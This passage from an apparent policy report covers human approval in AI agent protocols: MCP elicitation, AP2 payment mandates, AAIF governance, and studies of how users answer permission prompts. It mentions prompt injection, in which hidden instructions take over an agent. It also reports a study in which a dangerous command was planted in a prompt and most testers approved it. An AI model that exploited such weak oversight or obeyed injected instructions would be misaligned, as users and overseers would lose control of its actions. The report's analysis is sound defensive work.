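| Elicitation, form mode | Message | Server may ask; since November 2025 the host MUST let the user review and decline | Host, with the server's words | Server receives a reply but cannot tell who gave it |
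| Elicitation, URL mode | Message | Server may ask; host MUST get consent to open the link | Server's own web page | Server, if it makes the user sign in |
| Agent Client Protocol permission request | Message | Agent MAY ask; editor MAY answer automatically | Editor, with the agent's options | Agent receives a choice but cannot tell a click from a setting |
| WebMCP user interaction | Call to the browser | Page may ask | The page | The page, as far as it can tell a person's click from an agent's |

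The second column shows progress over these months, where three of the hooks are now messages that other companies' software can read. The third column shows less progress, because in every row the program about to act, or its developer, still decides whether the user hears about it. Only URL mode gives the party that holds the files good evidence that the user agreed, because the user decides outside the agent's application.

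### Seventeen months from specification to Claude

Programmers quickly added elicitation to MCP's libraries. krtkvrm (2025) submitted code for the Go library on 29 July, six weeks after the June revision. cbcoutinho (2025) submitted URL mode for the Python library on 5 November, eight days before the maintainers merged the proposal into the specification.

The makers of hosts took longer to show elicitation to users than libraries took to support it. *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes a feature that let agents built with Cloudflare's toolkit answer both modes from July 2026. The toolkit passes each request to a function that the developer writes, and the sample function only reports that it has not been implemented. An agent without such a function declares no support for elicitation, and the server can then use whatever fallback it has. On 24 July, Agent Client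 Protocol (2026) announced that it had adopted both modes of elicitation, which gave coding agents a standard way to ask users such questions in an editor.

Anthropic created MCP but was late to support elicitation. At the end of July 2026, the MCP connector in its API supported only tool calls, according to Zuplo's *Messages API MCP connector*. A test version of elicitation reached Claude Code on 23 October, in the terminal and a few developer tools but not in the desktop application, according to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced general availability on 24 November 2026, seventeen months after the specification first described the feature and a few months after a redesign of how servers and clients exchange the question.

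Because of the delay, a storage company whose server refused deletions from every client unable to ask the user would have turned away everyone using Claude's ordinary application until late 2026. Its realistic alternatives were to delete without asking or to rely on the host's prompt. Adding elicitation to the specification early therefore protected few of Claude's users in the meantime. It did keep the eventual change easy, because software without elicitation could keep ignoring it and nobody had to rewrite a working server.

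At launch, Diario TI named GitHub, the database company Supabase and the hosting company Railway as three services that used elicitation in Claude. Supabase can ask the user before it creates a paid project or runs a database command that destroys data. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 connectors for Claude at the time. Other services may have added elicitation without publicity, and many connectors only read data and have nothing to confirm. But each of the remaining developers still has to decide whether to ask.

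## September 2025 to 2026: payment protocols ask for signed approval

Payment protocols require much more proof of the user's approval than MCP or A2A. When an agent deletes the wrong file, the user loses the file and the storage company risks at most an unhappy customer. But if the agent buys the wrong shoes with her card, she can dispute the charge, and then the shop, the bank that issued the card or the user herself has to absorb the cost. All three want evidence of what she agreed to. The shop and the bank have no reason to take the agent maker's word for it, and they can refuse the transaction.

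Card payments have long relied on the assumption that a person clicked "buy" on a shop's website. McConnon's *AI shops, so you don't drop* reports that when OpenAI let people buy things inside ChatGPT in September 2025, Kate Soule of IBM wondered whether a purchase the customer later disowned would count as fraud. A year later, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), shops, banks and card networks still did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorised an agent to do.

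Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025, with more than 60 partners. It can run as an extension of A2A. The launch version had three signed documents, the Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. Version 0.2 has two, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate, but some guides, such as Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, still mention the original three.

### Two mandates, open or closed

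A mandate is a signed record of what an agent may do. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the credential provider (the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet). A closed mandate authorises a specific purchase, while an open mandate lets the agent choose within set limits.

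AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model, and so treats every agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user approves a mandate, called the trusted surface, therefore MUST NOT depend on a language model, and the programs that check mandates MUST use deterministic code.

If the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

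1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and the total.
2. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that basket.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example. It then signs both.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a token that stands in for the card number.
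5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with its own checkout, and its processor takes the payment.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* concedes that an ordinary checkout page could often replace this procedure, because the user sees the final basket either way. Mandates matter more when she is away. She then signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key:

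| Document | Signer if the user is present | Signer if she is away | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate: acceptable items and shops | Not needed | User, in advance | Shop |
| Open Payment Mandate: spending limit and payees | Not needed | User, in advance | Credential provider, network, processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate: this basket | User | Agent | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate: this amount, payee and card | User | Agent | Credential provider, network, processor |

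The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key.

### Shoes for up to $120

Suppose the user wants a certain running shoe, in red or blue, from either of two shops, and will pay up to $120. Without the encoding that hides details from companies that do not need them, her open Payment Mandate might look like this:

```json
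{"vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
 "constraints": [
   {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 12000},
   {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
     {"id": "shop-1", "name": "First Shoe Shop"},
     {"id": "shop-2", "name": "Second Shoe Shop"}]},
   {"type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxb..."}],
 "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
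                 "x": "QpSyxP...", "y": "37HLd7..."}},
 "exp": 1777593600}
```

The reference ties this document to her open Checkout Mandate, which lists the two versions of the shoe by product number, a quantity of one, and the same two shops. The "cnf" field holds the agent's key, and "exp" ends the permission at the start of 1 May 2026. The agent can choose the colour, the shop, the day and any price up to the limit:

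| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| The blue pair for $95 | The purchase goes through |
| The blue pair for $115 plus $15 delivery | The total is $130, so the credential provider must refuse |
| The red pair and some socks for $118 | The shop must refuse, because socks are not on the list |
| The red pair for $90 from a third shop | The shop and the credential provider must refuse |
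| A second pair for $95 from the other shop | The agent must not try, and the credential provider, network or processor MAY refuse |

If the price is $130, the credential provider finds that 13000 exceeds the limit of 12000, withholds the token and returns a signed receipt with an error. AP2 defines one error for a mandate that doesn't approve the requested action, which ends the attempt. It defines another for a constraint the checker cannot confirm, which can signal that the user should be brought back. A price over the limit seems to fit the first error. With either error, the agent can wait for a lower price or ask the user. If she agrees to $130, she signs closed mandates for that basket herself.

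The limit goes to the credential provider and the processor, so a shop that uses an outside processor does not have to learn that she was willing to pay $120. AP2 specifies amounts less carefully. It defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but its own example gives the maximum as 100.50. A program that misread her limit of 12000 as dollars would let the agent spend up to a hundred times what she approved.

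The second pair is a more serious problem, because the limit applies to each payment. The rule against reusing a mandate applies to the agent, which AP2 assumes an attacker may control. The documentation suggests keeping the signing key behind deterministic code, but an agent's maker may do this badly. AP2 claims that checking the constraints puts a strict bound on the worst financial result, but this is true only if someone outside the agent also keeps count of the payments. A credential provider can do that for purchases that pass through it, but a shop cannot see what the agent bought elsewhere.

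EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, has proposed a shared service in a 2026 draft. Shops, banks and networks would use it to register, look up and update a consumer's authorised intent, so that a cumulative budget could apply across different shops. EMVCo took comments until 30 September 2026 and has not yet turned the draft into a specification.

### What the signatures prove

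If the user disputes the shoe purchase, an adjudicator such as the card network can compare the mandates with the receipts. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the shop's checkout, a short code that changes if anybody alters the document. The adjudicator can therefore establish which basket the shop offered, which limits came with it, and whether the shop and the processor accepted it, which is much more than an MCP server's "accept" can prove.

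The evidence of the user's approval depends on who signed for her. In one AP2 model, an outside issuer, such as her bank, gives her a digital credential, and the shop trusts that issuer to ensure the trusted surface signs only after she consents. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the mandate and signs it with its own key, which it must keep away from the agent. A dishonest or careless provider could still sign something she never saw, and the signature would be valid. The shop would at least know which company to blame, which it does not learn from an MCP host's prompt.

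Neither model shows that the user understood the mandate, which the agent writes after working out what she wants from the conversation. One of AP2's examples is an order for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The credential provider can check the price, but none of the constraints AP2 defines can express "near the main stage". The agent would have to translate the phrase into a list of ticket types, and the user would have to notice if the list was wrong.

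A shopper's signed approval can also count against her. If she signed for the blue pair and it arrived, she will find it harder to argue that the agent misunderstood her, even if it did. AP2 leaves liability rules to the payment networks, so whether signed approval protects consumers depends on what those networks decide.

### OpenAI, Stripe and the card networks

In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, along with the Instant Checkout feature in ChatGPT. The buyer confirmed each purchase inside the chat. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), the buyer checked the delivery details and paid the merchant, which handled returns and customer support. The seller remained the "merchant of record", the business legally responsible for the sale, and could accept or decline transactions agent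 by agent, according to the protocol's website. This arrangement keeps the usual rules for a customer buying from a shop, but leaves open what happens if an agent buys while the customer is away.

Card networks have concentrated on identifying the agent and limiting its credentials. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, admits only registered and verified agents and gives them tokens that belong to a particular user. Visa announced a similar suite, Intelligent Commerce, a day later. Vorniceanu (2026) found in *The road to agentic commerce* that the industry still had to work out who was liable.

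American Express has made the clearest offer. It says it will, at some future date, protect eligible customers against charges caused by an agent's error if the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. Under its Intent Intelligence framework, published in October 2026, the customer approves her instructions and the company issues a token that limits the payment credential the agent can obtain. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* notes that the company would receive her intent before the agent buys, in time to act on it.

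The offer gives agent makers a commercial reason to ask for approval, because a customer whose agent sends no evidence gets no cover. A card issuer can change behaviour through its own terms, whereas Global Privacy Control needed a state government to penalise websites that ignored it. But according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), customers must first try to return the goods where possible, and claims may fail where the intent is subjective, with "best" and "really nice" as examples. People often use such words when they give instructions.

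Governance of these schemes is split:

- AP2 belongs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords. Google transferred ownership in April 2026, as it explained in Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that is developing it, according to the FIDO Alliance. The group also has Verifiable Intent, a compatible format for logging authorised actions, which Google and Mastercard wrote together.
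- The Agentic Commerce Protocol remains with OpenAI and Stripe. Anglera, a vendor, reported in July 2026 that it was still in beta and that a move to a neutral foundation was only a future possibility. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* also lists Meta as a founding maintainer, which the project's own description, as copied in April, does not.
- Mastercard, Visa and American Express each run their own scheme, although all three have joined the x402 Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for payments over the web, according to PYMNTS's *40 Finance and Tech Giants Unite to Standardize Agentic Payments*.

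Mastercard and Visa help write AP2's approval rules and will have to settle disputes over agent purchases, so they have a direct interest in whether the evidence of approval is reliable. The technology companies on A2A's steering committee have no comparable interest. Consumers may also end up paying for disputed purchases, but they do not chair either of FIDO's groups on agents.

### Very few purchases

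Instant Checkout has the best record of actual use, but that record is poor. OpenAI found that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not complete purchases there, according to Search Engine Land. In early March 2026, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was scaling the feature back. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports a survey from that month in which buying was the least common use of AI answer services among their regular users in the United States, Britain and Canada.

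Approval prompts probably did not cause this. AI Central's *The New Middlemen* says that buyers preferred shops' own sites, where they already had accounts and saved cards. The Agentic Commerce Protocol now sends them there. AI Central also reports that orders attributed to AI on Shopify had grown elevenfold since January 2025. These customers found a product through an AI service but paid in the shop's own checkout, so the figure does not measure purchases that agents completed.

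There is even less evidence of signed mandates in use. As of 28 July, Lumar (2026), which tracks how ready websites are for agents, had found no verified production deployment of AP2 outside Google's circle. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers. American Express said in October that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations. Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership on agent payments in June, but PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a plan to make such payments easier to accept and gives no count of purchases.

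Because of this lack of use, hardly anyone had to rewrite a working shop's software when two mandates replaced three before version 0.2. The lack of use also means that no one has tested the mandates against real disputes, inattentive customers or skilled thieves.

### Deleting files and sending mail

Little of AP2's authorisation model is specific to payments. Its documentation suggests that the model "could be applied more generally in the future", and other developers can define new kinds of mandate. A storage company could define one for deletions, with the names of the three budget drafts, the agent's key and an expiry time. The company's server would refuse to delete any file not on the list. This check would be easier than the one for shoes, because the server would only need to see whether the file is listed. The mandate would also supply the approval record that AGNTCY found missing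 from A2A. But AP2 does not yet cover one agent passing a mandate to another, so it would not solve the problem of long chains of agents.

The storage company has less reason to demand such a mandate. If the wrong draft disappears, the user usually bears the loss. The company would have to pay to build the check, and it would turn away every agent that could not supply a signature. No equivalent of a card network sets one rule for all storage companies and settles complaints. A signature also can't restore the file the way a refund restores the $120. Keeping deleted files for thirty days would probably help the user more.

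Mail is harder still. Her mail provider could check the recipients and the number of messages against a mandate, but most of the harm in a bad email comes from its wording, and nobody can write a limit like "up to $120" for that. She would have to sign the text of each message, and the agent would then only be drafting for her.

The design fits better where a company would pay for the mistake and also controls the system the agent acts on. An employer can require a signed approval before an agent restarts its payments service, because the employer would lose sales from a bad restart and runs the server that would enforce the rule. Contracts are another case. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepted and halts riskier choices until a person approves. In its example, a customer tells an agent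 to book a holiday for under $3,000, which approves a budget but not every choice within it. A spending limit alone would let the agent accept a fare she could not cancel.

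## December 2025 to August 2026: the protocols move to a foundation

By late 2025 the largest AI companies had built products on MCP, which their competitor Anthropic controlled. On 9 December Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation launched the same day. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the AAIF, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg. The same people continued to write the specification after the donation, so the move did not bring in others who might have had a different view of human approval.

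### What Anthropic handed over

The AAIF is a directed fund, the Linux Foundation's term for a body that collects money for a group of related open-source projects. Under *The LF Edge Foundation Charter* (2021), the charter of a similar Linux Foundation fund, the fund raises and spends the money while each project follows its own charter. The AAIF divides the work in much the same way. Its Governing Board decides on investments, the budget, recruiting members and admitting projects. MCP's maintainers, who look after the specification and its software, kept control of technical decisions. The MCP project told developers that "little changes" for MCP, and Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) said the governance model would stay the same.

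The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now legally a unit of LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company whose policies cover matters such as trademarks. According to MCP's governance page, LF Projects must approve any change to the project's governance rules, so Anthropic can no longer rewrite them alone. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and normally license it under Apache 2.0, which lets anybody copy and adapt it.

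### Who pays and who sits on the board

Organisations join the AAIF in one of four tiers. The Agentic AI Foundation lists these dues for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and others pay up to $20,000 more:

| Tier | Dues | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, eight places, all taken | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board and a say in which projects join |
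| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate somebody for a shared, elected seat on the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Can take part, but has no vote and no seat |

The Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page offered them "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". They also fill the Technical Committee, which reviews project applications. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), a director at AWS, announced his own appointment as chair of the board.

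The AAIF started with 49 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). In February 2026, it admitted its first additional Gold and Silver members, 97 in all, bringing the total to 146 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The total was 190 in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). The foundation reported 247 members in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and 305 by October.

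These announcements name or count 50 Gold members. If all of them stayed and paid the lower rate, Gold dues totaled $10 million (50 × $200,000), compared with $2.8 million (8 × $350,000) from the Platinum members. The Gold members still share their board representation, and Zhong Wu of Shopify took a seat for them in January 2026. Visa, American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo are all Gold members. Card issuers and networks have the strongest commercial interest in evidence that a person approved a purchase, but none has a guaranteed board seat.

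### Five projects, including A2A

Block contributed goose, an open-source agent, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file containing a software project's instructions for coding agents. By August 2026 the AAIF also hosted agentgateway, a program that handles routing, policy and monitoring between agents and other systems. A2A joined on 17 August as the fifth project.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a project applies through a form, and the Technical Committee then checks its status and health. If the committee accepts the project, the project adapts its arrangements to the Linux Foundation's. None of these steps concerns how the project treats human oversight.

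All eight companies on A2A's steering committee already belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation. AWS, Google and Microsoft were Platinum members, and Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow were Gold members. The move therefore gave A2A a new host but no new kind of participant, and the foundation did not mention any change to who decides on the specification in its announcement.

Neither protocol has solved the problem of carrying a person's approval from one company's agent to another company's tool, but a common host could still help. The Governing Board has set up seven working groups, and the one on identity and trust is to consider how agents can act autonomously "while maintaining a human in the loop", as Nalley put it. But the working groups send their proposals to the board and the Technical Committee, which cannot change MCP's text, so each project's own decision-makers would still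 have to agree to a common approval format.

### Who decides what MCP requires

In MCP, maintainers look after particular parts, such as a development kit, and Core Maintainers above them steer the specification. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed this structure in July 2025, five months before the donation, and described it as effectively how the project already worked. Membership belongs to individuals rather than companies, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization", and maintainers have no term limits.

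In GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who sits on MCP's steering group, describes how this feels from inside: "I don't meet with Anthropic, I meet with David." He is referring to David Soria Parra, who works for Anthropic.

In November 2026 there were two Lead Maintainers and six other Core Maintainers. Both Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, worked for Anthropic, according to the news digest Builder Daily (2026). Peter Alexander also worked there, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, as did Paul Carleton, according to Nalley. Cooper works for OpenAI and Clare Liguori for AWS. At least four of the eight are Anthropic employees, unless any of them have changed jobs since those sources appeared.

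Delimarsky worked for Microsoft when Anthropic donated the protocol, and by April 2026 he had moved to Anthropic and become a Lead Maintainer. He kept his place when he changed employers because membership belongs to the person. The rule protects maintainers from employers who want to replace them, but it also lets a company gain influence by hiring existing maintainers. Builder Daily called Liguori's appointment a "governance seat" for Amazon. That is wrong under the project's rules, but many outsiders probably see it that way.

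### From SHOULD to MUST

A consumer organisation might want to change one word in the specification, so that there MUST always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. It would need a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document with a technical specification and the reasons for it. The project requires a SEP for anything controversial or incompatible with existing software, and making a human compulsory would put every unattended agent in breach. Correcting a spelling mistake takes only a pull request, a proposed edit to the project's files on GitHub.

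Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced SEPs on 31 July 2025, taking the idea from similar documents in the programming languages Python and Rust. At first, maintainers looked through incoming proposals and chose which to sponsor. Under a rule from the autumn of 2026, a proposal normally needs a working group behind it. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* sets out the current procedure, which for the consumer organisation would go like this:

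1. It checks the project's roadmap, because proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and have to meet a higher standard.
2. It persuades the working group that covers the subject to sponsor the proposal. If the only group on the subject is an interest group, which discusses problems but cannot sponsor, that group can start a working group. The Core Maintainers can also sponsor a proposal but generally do not.
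3. It builds a working prototype, for example a client that holds back a tool call until somebody approves it. A written design without code is not enough.
4. A sponsor from the working group puts the proposal on the agenda of the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They look for a working prototype, a clear benefit, community support, and a fit with the roadmap and design principles. They can accept the proposal, reject it or send it back, and a Lead Maintainer can veto their decision.
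5. If they accept it, the author writes the final text, completes a reference implementation and, where the rules call for one, makes sure that a conformance test exists. The sponsor then marks the proposal final.

The second step is probably the hardest for an outsider. A proposal without a sponsor goes dormant after 180 days. A working group's leaders can close a proposal that does not fit the roadmap, but they must give reasons, and the author can appeal to the Core Maintainers (Model Context Protocol). Starting a new group requires support from two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer (Model Context Protocol).

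The guidelines also advise authors to try an idea as an extension first, if it can take that form. Extensions are optional additions to the protocol, so the hosts that never ask their users for approval could leave this one out. A storage company could still refuse deletion requests from clients that don't support it.

The maintainers have turned a recommendation into a requirement before. The first versions of MCP recommended that a server contact the client only while working on one of the client's requests. SEP-2260, from February 2026, made this compulsory in the July release. The MCP project said users would no longer get a question "out of nowhere". Other programs can see whether a server obeys this rule, but they could not see whether a host had shown a compulsory approval prompt. Requiring the prompt would also constrain the companies that make hosts, several of which employ Core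 Maintainers.

The consumer organisation would have a better chance if its rule applied only to clients that declare a user is present, and only when they use tools that can destroy data.

### A requirement without a test

Since the July 2026 release, a proposal that changes how MCP programs behave towards each other cannot become final until the project has a test for it. According to Model Context Protocol, the reason is that programmers translate the English specification into code, and two development kits presented as compliant sometimes behave differently.

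The sponsor has to ensure that a file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, each with a test or a reason for not testing it. A program that breaks a MUST fails the test, while one that departs from a SHOULD gets only a warning. The results affect how the project grades its official development kits. A kit needs to pass every test to be in the top tier and 80 per cent to be in the second. Changing a testable rule from SHOULD to MUST therefore has a practical effect on programmers.

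The testing rule covers only behaviour that another program can detect, such as the messages a client sends or the web addresses it opens. It exempts requirements on a program's internal workings and on "client rendering", which means what appears on the user's screen. A proposal that contains only exempt requirements needs no test. A requirement simply to have a human in the loop would be exempt. The Core Maintainers could accept it and the sponsor could mark it final, but no development kit would lose a point for ignoring it.

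The consumer organisation could avoid the exemption by requiring something in the message itself, such as the declared decision that one participant suggested for the Agent Client Protocol. If every tool call had to include a field identifying who or what had approved it, a test could fail any client that left the field empty. The test could not catch a client that automatically filled in "a person approved it". Still, a false entry would be a definite claim by the host's maker that an auditor or a court could compare with other evidence, and the existing clause creates no such record.

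The grades also apply only to official development kits. Anyone can run the tests on other software and publish the result, but the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and other hosts do not have to. An application may never show a prompt even if the kit it is built on fully supports them.

### Proposals on approval, audit and trust labels

As of November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists 45 as final and one as accepted. None has a title about approving tool calls, keeping audit records of them, or giving them trust labels. The five or six proposals for new tool annotations that were open in the spring are not among the 46. The index leaves out proposals that the maintainers rejected or that went dormant, so a missing proposal may have failed, lapsed or still be waiting. The index is therefore not evidence that vendors voted down a rule on approval.

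Several final proposals come close to the subject:

| Proposal | Created | What it does for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1024 | July 2025 | Sets security requirements for clients that install servers on the user's own computer |
| SEP-1036 | July 2025 | Lets a server send the user to its own web page for sensitive steps |
| SEP-414 | April 2025 | Fixes the names of the fields that let an operator trace one tool call through several programs |
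| SEP-1865 | November 2025 | Adds MCP Apps, interactive pages that a server can display inside a host |
| SEP-2260 | February 2026 | Stops servers from questioning the user unless a client's request is under way |

SEP-1024 shows that the maintainers will set requirements for client makers when the danger is obvious, as when a stranger's program is about to run on a user's computer. They have not set similar requirements for ordinary tool calls.

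Tracing comes closest to an audit record. With SEP-414, a company can follow a deletion from the host through the client to the server and whatever the server calls next, if each program passes the trace on. That helps an engineer find which call deleted a file. The trace does not have to include who approved the call, and the company running the software can change or delete its own records.

With MCP Apps, a user can stay in the chat and click a button on a page that the storage company designed. According to the release notes, any action started from such a page takes "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call". That path is the host's consent prompt, so a click in an MCP App gets the same protection that the host's maker chooses to give other tool calls.

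### Whether a neutral host prevents capture

Neutral hosting is meant to prevent one company from bending a standard to suit its own products. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that A2A's supporters, who include direct competitors, would not keep working together under rules that one of them controlled. Microsoft-owned GitHub adds that regulated companies will find MCP a safer choice. Both have an interest in the foundation's success, but a bank that plans to use MCP for ten years does have less to fear if Anthropic cannot change the licence or the governance rules on its own.

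*MCP in 2026*, a personal blog post, says that since the move "Anthropic can no longer unilaterally change the spec" (rajeeja, 2026), but the donation left the final say with the Lead Maintainers. If Builder Daily has their employers right, two Anthropic employees can block any proposal and choose who votes on the next one. The post also credits the move with bringing in a community process, but SEPs had existed since July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could refuse to implement a change that only Anthropic wanted, which would make it harder to push through, but they had the same power before December 2025, when Anthropic still owned the project.

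Nalley cites MCP Apps as evidence that the foundation has already helped. OpenAI and Anthropic developed MCP Apps together, and he says their collaboration was "made possible by MCP's move to the neutral governance structure of the AAIF". But the proposal for MCP Apps is dated 21 November 2025, eighteen days before the AAIF existed. The companies may have known by then that the move was coming, but they had evidently started to cooperate before it happened.

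A neutral foundation also does not remove an interest its members share. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all make hosts, so if a protocol required an approval prompt, each would have to add it and deal with the customers who disliked it. None of them has much reason to propose such a rule, although competition between them is a good defence against rules that favour one company.

Employment gives people more influence over the specification than membership fees do, because the board that the fees support does not write it. A person has to be an active member of the project for at least six months before becoming a maintainer, and the next step up is by invitation (Model Context Protocol). Working group leaders have to commit two to three hours a week. An engineer whose employer sells MCP products can do this work during working hours. A privacy organisation could also pay someone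 to do it, but would get nothing to sell in return.

Vendors' control has one advantage. The people who would have to accept a rule on human approval work for the companies that would have to implement it, so a rule they accepted would probably appear in ChatGPT or Claude soon afterwards. The IETF had no such control over the browser makers, who ignored the cookie rule it wrote in 1997.

### How outsiders can take part

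Anybody can report a problem with MCP, comment on a proposal or write one, without paying or joining the AAIF. Discussions take place on GitHub and the chat service Discord, which suits programmers because they use the same tools at work. The AAIF's Technical Committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch. A researcher who found that users approve prompts without reading them could report this in a GitHub issue, but to change the specification she would need a working group and somebody to build a prototype.

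The time allowed for comment can also be short. When the maintainers wrote the procedure for amending the governance rules, they chose a five-day comment period and rejected thirty days as excessive (Model Context Protocol). They reasoned that five days would include at least one meeting of the Core Maintainers, but those meetings are two weeks apart, so the comment period can fall between them. A charity whose policy staff meet once a month could miss the period entirely.

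Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join the AAIF for free, but without a vote. Some non-profits pay for membership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, is a Silver member. The Gates Foundation is a Gold member and can nominate a candidate for the shared seat, a right that costs $200,000. Anthropic's announcement said the AAIF would help agentic AI evolve "in the public interest", but the AAIF reserves no board seats for consumers, workers or researchers.

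Ordinary members have also had trouble getting involved. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), an article on the AAIF's own site, says that many members came with experience and firm opinions about standards but that the route to contributing "stayed foggy".

The older web standards bodies treat newcomers differently. The IETF has no members or dues, and anybody can join a working group's mailing list and publish a draft. A draft by one person, such as Wang's *JEP Conformance and Test Suite* (2026), has no formal standing. Before approving a standard, the IETF's steering group asks the whole organisation for comments for at least two weeks. The W3C charges its member organisations, which hold the votes, but it can admit unpaid experts to its working groups, and those groups have to respond to public comments. Its community groups, such as the one drafting WebMCP, are free and open to everyone.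 Like the IETF, MCP deals with individuals, while the AAIF's finances are closer to the W3C's. A nominating committee fills the IETF's steering group for two-year terms, whereas MCP's Lead Maintainers choose its Core Maintainers, who can stay indefinitely.

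## 2025 and 2026: what people do when asked to approve

Even if every MCP host had to ask before an agent deleted a file, the request would protect users only if they read it and were willing to refuse. By 2026 researchers had begun to measure how people respond to such requests. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents can ask for permission hundreds of times a day.

### How often people say yes

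The fullest usage data come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published when that feature launched in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

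Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study, which found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions and that the share grew with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval was the default, so part of the growth may come from people changing a setting that never suited them. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

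A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. A careful reader would also accept 97 per cent of requests if 194 out of 200 were harmless, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic cites as evidence of habit that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 per cent of individual requests, though a plan also gives a reader more to disagree with. Testing whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit requires inserting a request that a careful person would refuse.

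### Tests with a request that people should refuse

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid professional testers responded to permission prompts. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

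The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

Programmers describe the same decline in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped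 caring" after many similar requests.

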